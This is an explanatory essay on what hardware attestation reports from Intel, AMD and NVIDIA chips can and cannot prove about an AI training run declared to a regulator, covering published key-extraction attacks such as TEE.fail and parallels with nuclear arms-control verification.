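# What hardware attestation can and cannot prove about who trained an AI model and why

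## The claims in a training declaration and what an attestation report contains

Hardware attestation is a technique in which a computer chip signs a statement about itself and the software loaded on it, so that a remote party can check the machine's state without trusting its operator. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security specifications, describes the usual arrangement in its explainer *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). The maker builds a unique key pair into the device and issues a certificate for the key pair. The device signs claims with the private key, and a verifier checks the signed claims against a policy. A bank can use this to refuse business with a machine in an unknown state, and a cloud customer can use it to confirm that the provider runs the customer's code unaltered.

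The word "attestation" has a looser use too, which causes some confusion in AI policy. RAND's short guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also applies it to documents that record a model's approved uses and are not signed by any chip.

Suppose a company declares to a regulator that it trained a model, M, at its own site on 10,000 accelerators (the specialised chips, mostly GPUs, that do the arithmetic of AI training). Each accelerator does 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the cluster does 10¹⁹. The company says the whole run took 8×10²⁴ operations, which is 800,000 seconds of work, or a little over nine days at full rate. It also says the purpose was medical research. It submits attestation reports from the machines with the declaration.

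That number matters to the company because the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", and gives its developer extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Model M is at 80% of the threshold, and another 56 hours of training on the same machines would have put it over.

### Why anyone wants more than the company's word

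Regulators currently rely mostly on what companies tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that all of them rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. No jurisdiction had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. The US rules in the review came from a 2023 executive order, which a later order revoked in January 2025. The 2023 order also covered cloud providers with clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, ten times the size of the invented cluster.

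Export controls have a similar gap. The US restrictions of October 2022 and October 2023 on selling advanced AI chips to China depend on knowing who uses a chip after the sale and for what, and on detecting when chips are shipped through third countries. Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no way to get this information.

Treaty proposals have the most demanding requirements. Some would set up an international AI agency modeled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, others a secure-chips agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues that no agreement to restrict dangerous AI is viable without verification, because the incentive to cheat in secret is extreme and grows when each state suspects the others. Attestation is appealing here because it might let an inspector check a machine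 without reading the secrets on it, and several large cloud providers already sell machines that produce attestation reports. However, Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and finds that the ones treaties need most, including tamper-proof counting of operations on the chip, are the least mature.

### Taking the declaration apart

The declaration reads as one statement, but evidence that settles one part of it can be worthless for the next. A verifier does better to treat it as seven claims:

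- The chips are genuine: 10,000 real accelerators of the stated type, and real processors in the servers that drive them.
- The chips ran the software that the company names.
- That run produced model M, and not some other model.
- The machines stood at the company's site, and the company was the host, the party that runs the machines.
- The company was also the customer, who ordered the run, and the controller, who decided on it and gets the model.
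- The purpose was medical research.
- The company left nothing out: no further runs, machines or stages of training that belonged in the declaration.

People use "operator" for host, customer and controller alike. This is harmless when one company is all three, but in a rented data centre they may be three firms in three countries. The claim that nothing is missing concerns completeness, while the claims above it on the list concern correctness, meaning whether what the company did declare is true. The total of 8×10²⁴ operations is not listed separately because it follows from the number of chips, the software they ran, how long they ran, and the claim that nothing is missing.

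### Hashes, signatures and isolated machines

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file of any length. SHA-384, the main hash function in Intel's and AMD's reports, always produces 48 bytes. Changing a single character of the input gives an unrelated output, so two parties who hold the same hash can be confident that they are referring to the same file. A measurement is a hash of software or settings that the hardware records as they load. It shows which file loaded but not what the file does. To judge that, the verifier needs a reference value, which is the measurement it expects to see, and some reason to trust the software that value identifies. The Trusted Computing Group likewise says that a software hash is meaningful only if something real, such as an audit, supports it.

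A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly those bytes. To show whose key it is, the holder can provide a certificate, which is a statement signed by someone else that a given public key belongs to a given device or company. The verifier must check the certificate's signature too, and so on up a certificate chain until it reaches a key it had already decided to accept. For chips, that last key usually belongs to the manufacturer.

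Every such chain ends in a root of trust, a component or key that the rest of the chain relies on but nobody checks. It is usually a secret that the maker placed in the chip. The maker's certificate for it is an endorsement, a signed statement in which a third party vouches for a chip or key.

An old report still has a valid signature, so a dishonest operator could save one from when the machine was correctly configured and present it later. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the chip must sign along with the rest of the report.

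A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can produce attestation reports. The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that no software on the machine can read. Early versions protected one specially written program at a time, but newer ones protect a confidential virtual machine, which is a whole virtual computer with its own operating system. This suits AI work much better because developers do not have to rewrite their software. Intel's version of this newer kind is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's recent accelerators also have a confidential mode, with a separate chain of certificates.

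### Who does what

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, introduced the names that most of the field now uses for the parties in this process. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind most internet protocols, published it for information only, though people often call it a standard.

In this scheme, the attester is the device that produces signed evidence about itself, which chip makers call an attestation report. The verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign properly, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements that a healthy device should show.

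In the invented case, the company's servers are the attesters and the regulator is the relying party. The verifier could be the regulator's own laboratory or a service that the chip maker runs. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the company sends its reports to a verifier, gets a signed result and shows that result to the regulator, much as a traveller shows a passport instead of a birth certificate. In the background-check model, the regulator receives the reports and forwards them to a verifier it has picked. A regulator that uses the passport model accepts somebody else's judgement about which firmware is too old and which software is acceptable.

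One organisation can fill several roles. Intel describes an arrangement for servers with NVIDIA accelerators in which Intel's service checks the processor's report and NVIDIA's service checks the accelerator's. NVIDIA also supplies the reference values and issued the certificates used in the accelerator check, so a regulator who uses its service relies on NVIDIA as endorser, reference value provider and verifier for the accelerators.

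### One report, from boot to verdict

Suppose the company put eight accelerators in each server, which makes 1,250 servers, and suppose the servers have Intel processors. Follow one of them.

When the server powers on, a small program in read-only memory runs first, followed by the firmware, a bootloader (the program that finds and starts the operating system), the core of the operating system, and then applications. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it, so every stage is recorded before it runs. Birkholz and colleagues add that the bootloader must not be able to alter the record about itself, so the stage before it has to sign that record or store it where the bootloader can't change it.

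A confidential virtual machine goes through its own version of this. The processor first measures the TDX Module, a piece of Intel software that enforces the boundary between the virtual machine and the host. When the host launches the virtual machine, the hardware record takes in a hash of its initial contents. Four further registers can then record what loads afterwards. Software can add to these registers but cannot overwrite them. If a register holds the value R and the next component has the hash m, the new value is

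R′ = SHA-384(R ‖ m)

where ‖ means that one string follows the other. The final 48 bytes therefore depend on every component and on the order in which they came, and a program that loads late cannot erase the trace of one that loaded early. Nothing obliges anybody to add a given file in the first place, though, which becomes a serious matter with training code and data.

The verifier sends its nonce. The virtual machine puts the nonce into a free 64-byte field and asks the hardware for a report. The hardware builds the report from the measurements, the virtual machine's settings and those 64 bytes. The quoting enclave, a small isolated program on the same server, then confirms that the report came from this server and signs it, according to Intel's guide for data-centre staff.

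The verifier then has to establish that the enclave's key can be trusted. A second key, tied to that particular server, signs the enclave's key. Intel issues a certificate for the second key once someone has registered the server with it, and that certificate links through an intermediate one to Intel's root certificate. AMD's chain is a little shorter. According to *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, documentation from the confidential-computing software company Edgeless Systems, it runs from AMD's root certificate through an intermediate to a signing key in the chip itself. The chip derives this key from its own secret and its firmware version numbers, so the signing key is tied to the firmware version the machine reports. Both designs depend on the keys staying secret, which has proved hard to ensure.

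Once the verifier has validated the chain, it compares the report's contents with the values it expects. Intel lists the usual checks: the signature leads back to Intel, the firmware and other protective components are at the required version, the measurements match the reference values, and the 64 free bytes contain the expected nonce. The verifier decides which checks to run and how strictly to apply them.

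Checking an attestation report often gives a result other than yes or no. Intel's verification software has nine possible results, including a clean pass, a bad signature, and a key or platform that Intel has revoked. Several others mean that the signature is valid but the server lacks a security patch, or has settings that may leave it open to a known weakness. A regulator has to decide in advance how to treat servers with these intermediate results, because a group of 1,250 servers will probably include some.

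The result also depends on when the verifier checks the report. The verifier uses lists of revoked certificates and acceptable firmware versions, which Intel sets to expire 30 days after download. A report that passes in March can fail in May if Intel learns of a new weakness in between. A regulator checking the report a year after training must therefore choose whether to judge the servers by what was known then or what is known now. Neither choice is obviously right, and a weakness discovered in May may already have been exploitable in March.

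Each accelerator in the server produces its own report, so the folder for the run holds at least 1,250 processor reports and 10,000 accelerator reports. Birkholz and colleagues allow for such composite devices, in which one lead attester can gather the other attesters' reports and add evidence about how the parts fit together.

The nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the number. The signed values may be much older, since the launch measurement dates from when the virtual machine started and many TEEs have no trustworthy clock. In a nine-day run, a report that answers a challenge on day five shows that a genuine machine had started this software at some earlier point, but not how much computing it did in between. A verifier who arrives after the run can no longer send a challenge that covers it. Unless someone arranged for challenges during training, the only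 evidence for the dates in the folder is the company's word.

### What is in the report, and what is not

Intel specifies that the main part of its report is 584 bytes long. It holds the version numbers of the protective components, a measurement of the TDX Module, the launch measurement of the virtual machine, and the four registers for later measurements. It also holds flags for the virtual machine's settings, three identifiers that software defines, and the 64 free bytes. One flag records debug mode, in which the host can read the virtual machine's private memory, and Intel says to treat any virtual machine with that flag set as untrusted.

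AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines a report with much the same core fields, plus an identifier unique to the chip. One host setting replaces the chip identifier with zeros. Another replaces the signature with zeros, which a careful verifier would notice at once.

The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 detailed items for accelerators. These are the verifier's findings rather than the raw report. Most concern certificates and whether the reference values were available and valid. The rest give the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements and the nonce match, and whether debugging is on.

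Set against the seven claims in the declaration, the fields of all three makers come out like this:

| Claim | Fields that bear on it | Who sets the value |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine chips | Signature and certificates, hardware model, chip identifier, firmware versions | Chip and maker |
| Stated software | Launch measurement, later measurements, driver version, debug flag | Hardware, with software feeding the later registers |
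| This model | None; a hash could go into the free bytes | Software in the virtual machine |
| Place and host | None for place; some free fields that the host can fill | Host |
| Customer and controller | An "owner" identifier; hashes of keys given at launch | Whoever prepares and launches the virtual machine |
| Purpose | None | Nobody |
| Nothing omitted | None | Nobody |

No maker's attestation report has a field for the number of operations either. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator does have operation counters, but Ansari rates them the weakest basis for metering against a dishonest party, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

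Some field names can be misread as proof of who ran a computation or why. Intel describes the owner field in its format as a "software-defined ID", meaning any 48 bytes that someone chose to put there. A company can use it to tell its own virtual machines apart, but it does not connect them to a legal person. Under the same specification, another part of the signature data may indicate the customer or the geography, but software writes that entry too, and no sensor or registry verifies it. The manufacturer's endorsement does not identify who has the device, because it covers only the device itself. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a firm that wants only its own laptops on the network but cannot distinguish them from other healthy laptops of the same make by endorsement alone. An IETF draft for encoding Intel's reports includes a claim called "intuse", for intended use, but it refers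 to the use of the signed token, not of the computation.

The gaps reflect the user the designers had in mind. The typical user of a confidential virtual machine rents a computer from a cloud provider they distrust. They already know who ordered the work and why, and they wrote or chose the software, so they only need to check that the provider's machine is running it in proper isolation. A regulator looking at model M instead has doubts about the party that ordered the work and chose the software, which in this case also owns the building.

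The company's software could hash the entire declaration, including place and purpose, and put the hash in the report's 64 free bytes, and the chip would sign it without checking whether the declaration is true. AMD states that its firmware does not interpret the data in that field, so the same hardware would also sign a hash of the opposite declaration. The signature does establish that the software in this particular virtual machine supplied those bytes. If the verifier knows that software and knows that it writes only, say, the hash of the weights it has just finished training, then the bytes are evidence about the model. If the software copies what someone typed in, the regulator gets only a signature on a statement it already had.

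Even well-behaved software cannot prove that a training declaration leaves nothing out, because each attestation report describes only one device. Ten thousand good accelerator reports can show that 10,000 accelerators were in the stated condition when they signed. If the company ran another 3,000 in a second building, those chips would never have to answer a challenge, and the regulator would receive exactly the same reports.

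## Checking that the chip is genuine and its key has not been stolen

The regulator in the invented case now holds 1,250 processor reports and 10,000 accelerator reports. An ordinary laptop could check all their signatures in minutes. But a valid signature shows only that somebody used a particular private key. The signature is evidence about a chip only if the key has never left that chip, and researchers have repeatedly extracted keys since 2018.

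### Keys placed at manufacture

NVIDIA's root of trust is an identity key that it burns into each GPU's fuses, tiny parts of the chip that the factory can set only once. NVIDIA has published only part of what happens next. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, works out much of the rest for the H100 accelerator by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip. Only one small security processor in the GPU can read the identity key. When the GPU starts up, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

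That certificate is the lowest in a chain of five. Above it are the device's identity certificate, one for the NVIDIA authority that provisions the chips, one for the GPU model, and NVIDIA's root certificate. The top three reach the verifier through the GPU's driver, which the audited company installed and could have altered to supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. NVIDIA's verification software therefore discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It also checks with an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

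The software then looks at the report, which has 64 records for measurements of firmware and settings. It reads the driver and firmware versions, downloads NVIDIA's signed files of reference values for those versions, and compares the measurements with them. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

NVIDIA and AMD both derive the signing key from the firmware, which lets them recover from some thefts. If a bug in one firmware version leaks the key, the maker can ship a fix. The chip then derives a new key that the thief has never seen, and verifiers stop accepting the old version. This doesn't work if the weakness is in the hardware, because the new key leaks the same way the old one did.

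Revocation works only if the chip maker knows that a key has been stolen. Researchers who extract a key normally tell the maker and then publish. A company that extracted keys from its own servers to mislead a regulator would do neither, so its certificates would stay valid.

Intel's arrangement depends more heavily than the others on one small program. TDX relies on SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE for single programs, and the quoting enclave is an SGX program. Another SGX program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, holds the server's own key, which certifies the quoting enclave. If someone gets that key, every SGX and TDX report from the server is in doubt. AMD keeps its signing key in the chip itself, which made a difference in 2025.

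The verifier also depends on the makers long after the sale. Intel lets customers check NVIDIA accelerators with a local verifier instead of NVIDIA's cloud service, but the local verifier still fetches the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. A regulator in a country that has fallen out with the United States could lose access to both.

A verifier also cannot compile a full list of the parts it relies on. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two processors inside the GPU produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk names one and NVIDIA's patents name the other. They judged this harmless, since users have to trust both anyway. Some boards also have a controller made by Microchip that checks the GPU's earliest firmware. Gu and colleagues also scanned the GPU's control registers from the host with confidential mode on. Almost all of them returned zeros, as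 they should, but 1,042 fields returned real values, and no public document explains what most of NVIDIA's registers do.

### How many chips one check can cover

Attestation for NVIDIA accelerators at first covered only one GPU at a time, a serious limit for training, where thousands of GPUs constantly exchange data. As late as July 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reported that NVIDIA had disabled multi-GPU support in its then-current release. Papers from 2026 still report the limit, including the later H100 study by much the same team, whose test server had eight GPUs but could assign only one to a confidential virtual machine.

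NVIDIA's newer documents contradict this. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes eight-GPU modes for both chip generations, and NVIDIA now advertises protection across a whole rack of its newest generation, Rubin.

| Generation and mode | GPUs in one protected group | Traffic between those GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Does not arise |
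| Hopper, "Protected PCIe" | 8, plus the 4 switches that connect them | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Rubin, in the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72, plus 36 processors | Encrypted |

For a while, the documentation described support that the software did not yet provide. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on the NVIDIA Developer Forums, a user with eight B200 accelerators, a Blackwell model, complained that the link between them did not appear in a confidential virtual machine. The reply was that a later release would add the feature. The user later confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with a newer driver, and NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use.

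Hopper's unencrypted links raise different concerns for different verifiers. A cloud customer would worry that the host could read the traffic. A regulator doesn't much mind if a company reads its own data, but would want to know whether the host could alter the traffic during a run.

NVIDIA's reference design for containers (packaged applications) requires every GPU on a server to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine. This happens to help a verifier, because a server with eight GPUs should then produce eight reports, and a missing one needs an explanation. Intel's verification service accepts up to eight GPUs per request, so checking the hypothetical cluster would take 1,250 requests.

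NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, with no effect on speed afterwards. This suits a customer who is about to hand over a secret, but a regulator would also want challenges during the training run.

The same 10,000 accelerators would fill 139 Rubin racks, and the difficulty would then be showing that the parts belong together. Each device signs only its own report, so 72 valid GPU reports do not establish that the GPUs share a rack or are connected to the processors whose reports came with them. In a June conference talk, two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), listed among the open problems how to tie separate components into one trusted system so that nobody can substitute one device for another or relay an answer from somewhere else. They also listed inconsistent implementations across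 the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

The engineers' list of open problems is a better guide than NVIDIA's much less cautious press release, which says that the rack's attestation ensures that the system is "tamper-proof".

In the invented cluster, Intel signs for the processors and NVIDIA for the accelerators, so faking a record with the makers' help would take both companies. In the Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA makes both the processors and the GPUs, so it vouches for both.

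### Foreshadow and SGX.Fail

The first published thefts used only software. Foreshadow, released by an academic team in 2018, exploited a flaw in the way Intel processors guess ahead to save time. An attacker had to be able to run code on the target machine, but needed no special equipment or physical access. The researchers read secrets out of SGX, including the key that signed attestation reports, and could then sign reports for programs that had never run in SGX.

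A verifier would have seen a valid signature from the stolen key and no sign of a problem. It could not have told which machine the key came from, because Intel's scheme at the time made signatures from different machines indistinguishable to protect users' privacy. One stolen key therefore damaged confidence in every SGX machine. Intel fixed the flaw with processor updates and issued new keys.

SGX.Fail, from 2022, examined what happens after fixes like that one. Updates took a long time to reach the machines that needed them, and services kept accepting reports from machines with publicly known flaws because refusing them would have locked out many paying users. The researchers used one such flaw to get the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX to keep its users' transactions private. The verifier had the information it needed to refuse the machine, but its policy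 was too loose. A regulator faces the same choice about how strict to be when Intel's software returns an intermediate result.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Three attacks in the autumn of 2025 targeted the hardware. A processor with a TEE encrypts data before writing it to the memory modules, so someone who taps the wires between them should see only ciphertext. But on servers the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who cannot decrypt anything can still notice these repeats, which can reveal a key.

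The makers accepted this weakness as a trade-off. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, the earlier SGX for personal computers did not have it but protected only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up the stronger scheme so that it could protect a terabyte on servers.

Battering RAM came first. It attacked both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP with a device built for around $50. The device sits between the processor and a DDR4 memory module, the older type of server memory, and misdirects some of the traffic. On AMD, the attack let a tampered virtual machine show the attestation report of a clean one, so the verifier would have seen the correct measurement and a real AMD signature.

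WireTap followed within days. It only observed the memory traffic, using equipment that cost about $1,000, and extracted an SGX attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, describes both attacks as specific to old hardware, its third-generation Xeon server processors with DDR4 memory.

That defence lasted a few weeks. At the end of October 2025, Chuang and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a small security company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. They later presented it as a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They demonstrated the attack on fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and on AMD's Zen 5, and Intel's notice also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected.

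Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for this sort of eavesdropping cost about $170,000, and some blockchain projects had relied on that figure, or on the general idea that only well-funded laboratories could carry out such attacks. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes.

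The team extracted the provisioning key, which certifies the quoting enclave, from an Intel server in UpToDate status, Intel's term for a clean pass. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report they liked, including reports about software that had never run under any protection. A regulator who received such a report would see a signature leading back to Intel, current firmware, the expected measurements and the right nonce. No field would look wrong, and no stricter policy would have caught the forgery.

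The AMD result was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from a program running inside a virtual machine, but they did not extract AMD's own attestation key. The attack got around an AMD feature that hides a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the host's software but does not block a device attached to the memory wires. The result still matters to a regulator, because a program that signs training records inside a virtual machine could lose its key in the same way.

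#### Accelerator work outside the protected area

The most important finding for AI is that a workload can pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running without any TEE protection. Chuang and colleagues showed this by using their forged Intel reports to attack two applications built on dstack, a toolkit from the blockchain company Phala Network for running applications inside TDX. One application hosts programming notebooks, and the other serves as a front end to a language model.

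The team presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer, without stealing an NVIDIA key. This worked because a GPU cannot establish by itself which server it is working for. Intel's guide explains that trust in the GPU depends on the processor's TEE, which collects the GPU's evidence and runs the encrypted channel to it. Once someone can forge the processor's half of the attestation, nothing connects the GPU in the report to the GPU doing the work. NVIDIA's engineers still listed this substitution problem as open eight months later.

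Even if the regulator assumes the worst, the company's 11,250 reports still provide some evidence. None of these five attacks extracted an NVIDIA key, so 10,000 accelerator reports, each with a different identifier and all answering a fresh nonce, indicate that the company had access to 10,000 real accelerators. They no longer show that those accelerators were in the declared servers or did the declared work.

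The processor reports are weaker evidence. Because Intel ties its certificates to individual servers, a careful verifier would notice if 1,250 reports all traced back to one server's certificate. If they trace back to 1,250 different certificates, there are 1,250 real processors somewhere, but the verifier cannot tell whether anyone has stolen their keys.

#### What the makers say

Intel's notice says that physical attacks like TEE.fail remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation, for the same reason.

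NVIDIA's position is less clear. Its 2025 white paper lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, which it explains as making sure that devices inserted on connections such as DDR memory cannot leak data or code. TEE.fail is such a device. The paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" without saying what separates them from basic ones, but TEE.fail is hard to call sophisticated, since it uses $1,000 of second-hand parts. NVIDIA also relies on Intel or AMD to encrypt the server's memory, and both disclaim this attack, so no company guarantees protection against it.

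A fix for existing servers looks unlikely. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes no microcode update can change how its current processors encrypt memory, and they expect the attack to stay viable for the foreseeable future. Software inside the TEE could disguise the repeats, but The Hacker News reported that this would probably be expensive. The same article reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

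### When the party under audit owns the machine

Schneier replies to the makers that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This is a fair description of the marketing but a little harsh as a criticism of the engineering, because the makers have a decent case for excluding physical attacks in ordinary cloud computing.

When a hospital rents a confidential virtual machine, the cloud provider could send a technician to attach a device to the server, but it would be risking its business to read one customer's files. An outside thief would first have to get into the data centre. The TEE still protects the hospital from more likely dangers, such as another customer's malicious code or a curious administrator working remotely. It is therefore sensible to advise the hospital to choose a provider it trusts.

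The usual safeguards against key theft don't apply when a regulator audits a training run, because the company under audit is also the host. It employs the technicians and can take a server offline for a month, so it can try to extract a key without breaking in. There is no customer to complain, and only the regulator is deceived. Advice to choose a trusted host doesn't help, since a regulator who could trust the company would not need the attestation reports.

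Blockchain networks have been in roughly this position for years, so they offer the best available preview. Chuang and colleagues targeted them because many let anyone join with their own machine, wherever it is, provided its attestation passes. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum ecosystem, handles millions of dollars a month and uses TDX to prevent the operators of its machines from cheating. The team showed that a dishonest operator could read BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. Secret Network, which had a market value of $57 million, gives every machine the same master key, so the memory traffic of one machine was enough to expose the confidential contracts of all of them.

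After the disclosure, several blockchain projects began to accept only chips that a cloud provider or other known party vouches for, so they now depend on that party being trustworthy.

NVIDIA's newest product, Confidential Bare Metal, lets an AI developer rent an entire server and keep its model secret from the data centre's owner. NVIDIA launched it on 21 October 2026, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. NVIDIA says the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted" in this arrangement. That suits a lab worried about the data centre's owner, but not a regulator auditing the lab, because the lab is one of the trusted parties. A confidential virtual machine at least aims to keep out whoever runs the host software, so a verifier needs to know which arrangement produced a report before relying on it.

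Attacks on the GPU itself are harder, and the makers' confidence is better justified here. The GPU's memory sits inside the same package as the chip, so there is no exposed wire to tap. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model excludes opening the package, and that doing so is difficult and very likely to ruin the chip. That risk is a strong deterrent for a thief with one stolen GPU, but a weaker one for a government or a company with 10,000 GPUs, either of which could afford to ruin some.

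#### The chip maker's government

Everything so far assumes that the chip's maker is honest. The maker's root key can certify any key, including one that was never inside a chip. A report signed with such a key would pass every check in this section, because they all rely on the maker's root key. No public evidence suggests that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA has ever certified such a key, and any of them would suffer badly if it came out.

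However, all three are American companies. If China were verifying an American lab under a treaty, it would have to trust that the US government would not order an American chip maker to help the lab cheat. The US would have the same problem with a Chinese lab that trained on Chinese chips. A cloud customer can treat the chip maker as a neutral party, but in a treaty between rival states the maker is subject to one side's laws. Requiring signatures from two makers helps only if they are subject to different governments. This is one reason to consider purpose-built verification hardware that both sides help develop.

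I don't think this is a reason for states to discard the reports. Falsifying records across 1,250 servers takes a group of people to handle the hardware, and any of them could talk to journalists or inspectors, whereas one person can type a false number into a form. Attestation makes lying harder for a company that is careless or only mildly dishonest, but it would probably give a determined state little trouble.

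### Signatures that have to last

The attacks above steal a key from the hardware. A break in the mathematics behind the signatures would make that unnecessary.

In a sample verification result that Intel published for a pair of accelerators, the GPUs' certificates expire on 31 December 9999, while the certificates behind NVIDIA's reference values expire in late 2027. The difference makes sense because NVIDIA can sign new reference values whenever it likes, but it cannot put a new identity key into a GPU that has left the factory. In practice, the device certificate lasts until somebody breaks the signature scheme, and nobody can know that date in advance.

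The Intel keys that TEE.fail extracted use a signature scheme called ECDSA, as do AMD's attestation reports. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the matching public key, which every certificate contains, so a forger would not need access to the server.

Makers can build quantum-resistant signatures into future chips. On chips already sold, a firmware update might create a quantum-resistant attestation key, but the old type of identity key would still have to sign it, so the chain of signatures would be no stronger than before. Intel already faces a similar problem with memory encryption, where it knows of a weakness that it cannot patch.

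In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their models had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. They named no algorithm, so the statement gives a verifier no grounds for rejecting attestation reports. It would still be unwise to draft a thirty-year treaty that depends on a cryptographic scheme built into today's chips staying secure for the whole term.

Old reports are easier to protect. The regulator can keep the company's folder itself and, on the day it arrives, give a hash of the whole folder to several other parties. Someone who breaks the scheme in 2035 could then forge a convincing report dated 2026, but adding it to the folder would change the hash. The regulator has to share the hash before the scheme is broken, because a later hash would not prove what the folder contained before then.

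Chips still in service are a bigger problem. If the scheme fails while the company's accelerators have years of use left, the regulator can't trust any report they sign from then on, and can restore attestation only by having the company replace the hardware.

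## Choosing verification equipment that both sides can trust

A state that distrusts a rival's chip makers could ask for verification equipment that both sides helped make. The same need arose in nuclear arms control decades ago, and the programmes that tried to meet it left a public record of what worked and where progress stalled.

Suppose a nuclear-armed state agrees to dismantle a warhead and invites inspectors to confirm that a closed container holds weapons plutonium. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector outside the container can identify it. But the readings also contain clues to the weapon's composition and design, which the inspected state (the "host" in arms control) will not share. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the host to help others build nuclear weapons.

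If the host supplies the detector, the inspectors have to worry that it gives a good result for any object. If the inspectors bring their own, the host has to worry that it keeps a copy of the readings. In arms control, equipment authentication assures the inspectors that the readings are true, and equipment certification assures the host that the device leaks no secrets. Steps that help one side often hurt the other. For example, inspectors gain confidence by opening a device and taking it home to study, but the host can't allow that once the device has been near a warhead.

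Similarly, an AI developer under audit may be willing to let a regulator learn that a run stayed under 10²⁵ operations, but it does not want the regulator's staff, or a rival government's, to copy the model.

### Measuring a secret object

The usual answer is an information barrier, a set of technical and procedural controls that lets an instrument take whatever readings it needs but releases only an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail".

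Behind the barrier, the instrument can compare an object with a template, which is a stored signature of one type of warhead, or with a few agreed attribute thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A template requires a closer match, but somebody first has to record it from an object that is certainly a warhead, and then store that secret recording somewhere both sides trust. The parties can publish the attributes, but any object that meets the thresholds passes, including plutonium that was never in a weapon.

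Software attestation works like a template check, with the reference value as the template. A rule such as "fewer than 10²⁵ operations" is an attribute. Checking this attribute would reveal much less about the model, but no current accelerator has a trustworthy way to measure it.

### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, worked on a way to put plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons under permanent international monitoring. Thomas Shea ran the IAEA's office for the project. According to Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, the parties considered four levels of ambition:

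1. Accept only unclassified material.
2. Accept classified material, without trying to show that it is a warhead or a part of one.
3. Confirm that the items are warheads or specific parts of them.
4. Start earlier, and confirm the removal of warheads from their missiles or bombers.

They chose level 2 because level 1 needed no new methods, while level 3 raised much greater security concerns and the problem of finding templates the IAEA could trust.

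The resulting system tested whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1 (which separates weapons-grade material from what power reactors usually produce), and whether the mass was above a threshold for the facility. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), written by technical experts from all three parties, describes the design. A gamma-ray detector and a neutron counter sat inside shielded cabinets. The software was as small as possible and was stored on memory chips that nobody could rewrite. The inspector saw only yes or no, while the classified readings stayed in memory that lost its contents when the power went off. A separate "security watchdog" cut the power if anyone broke in.

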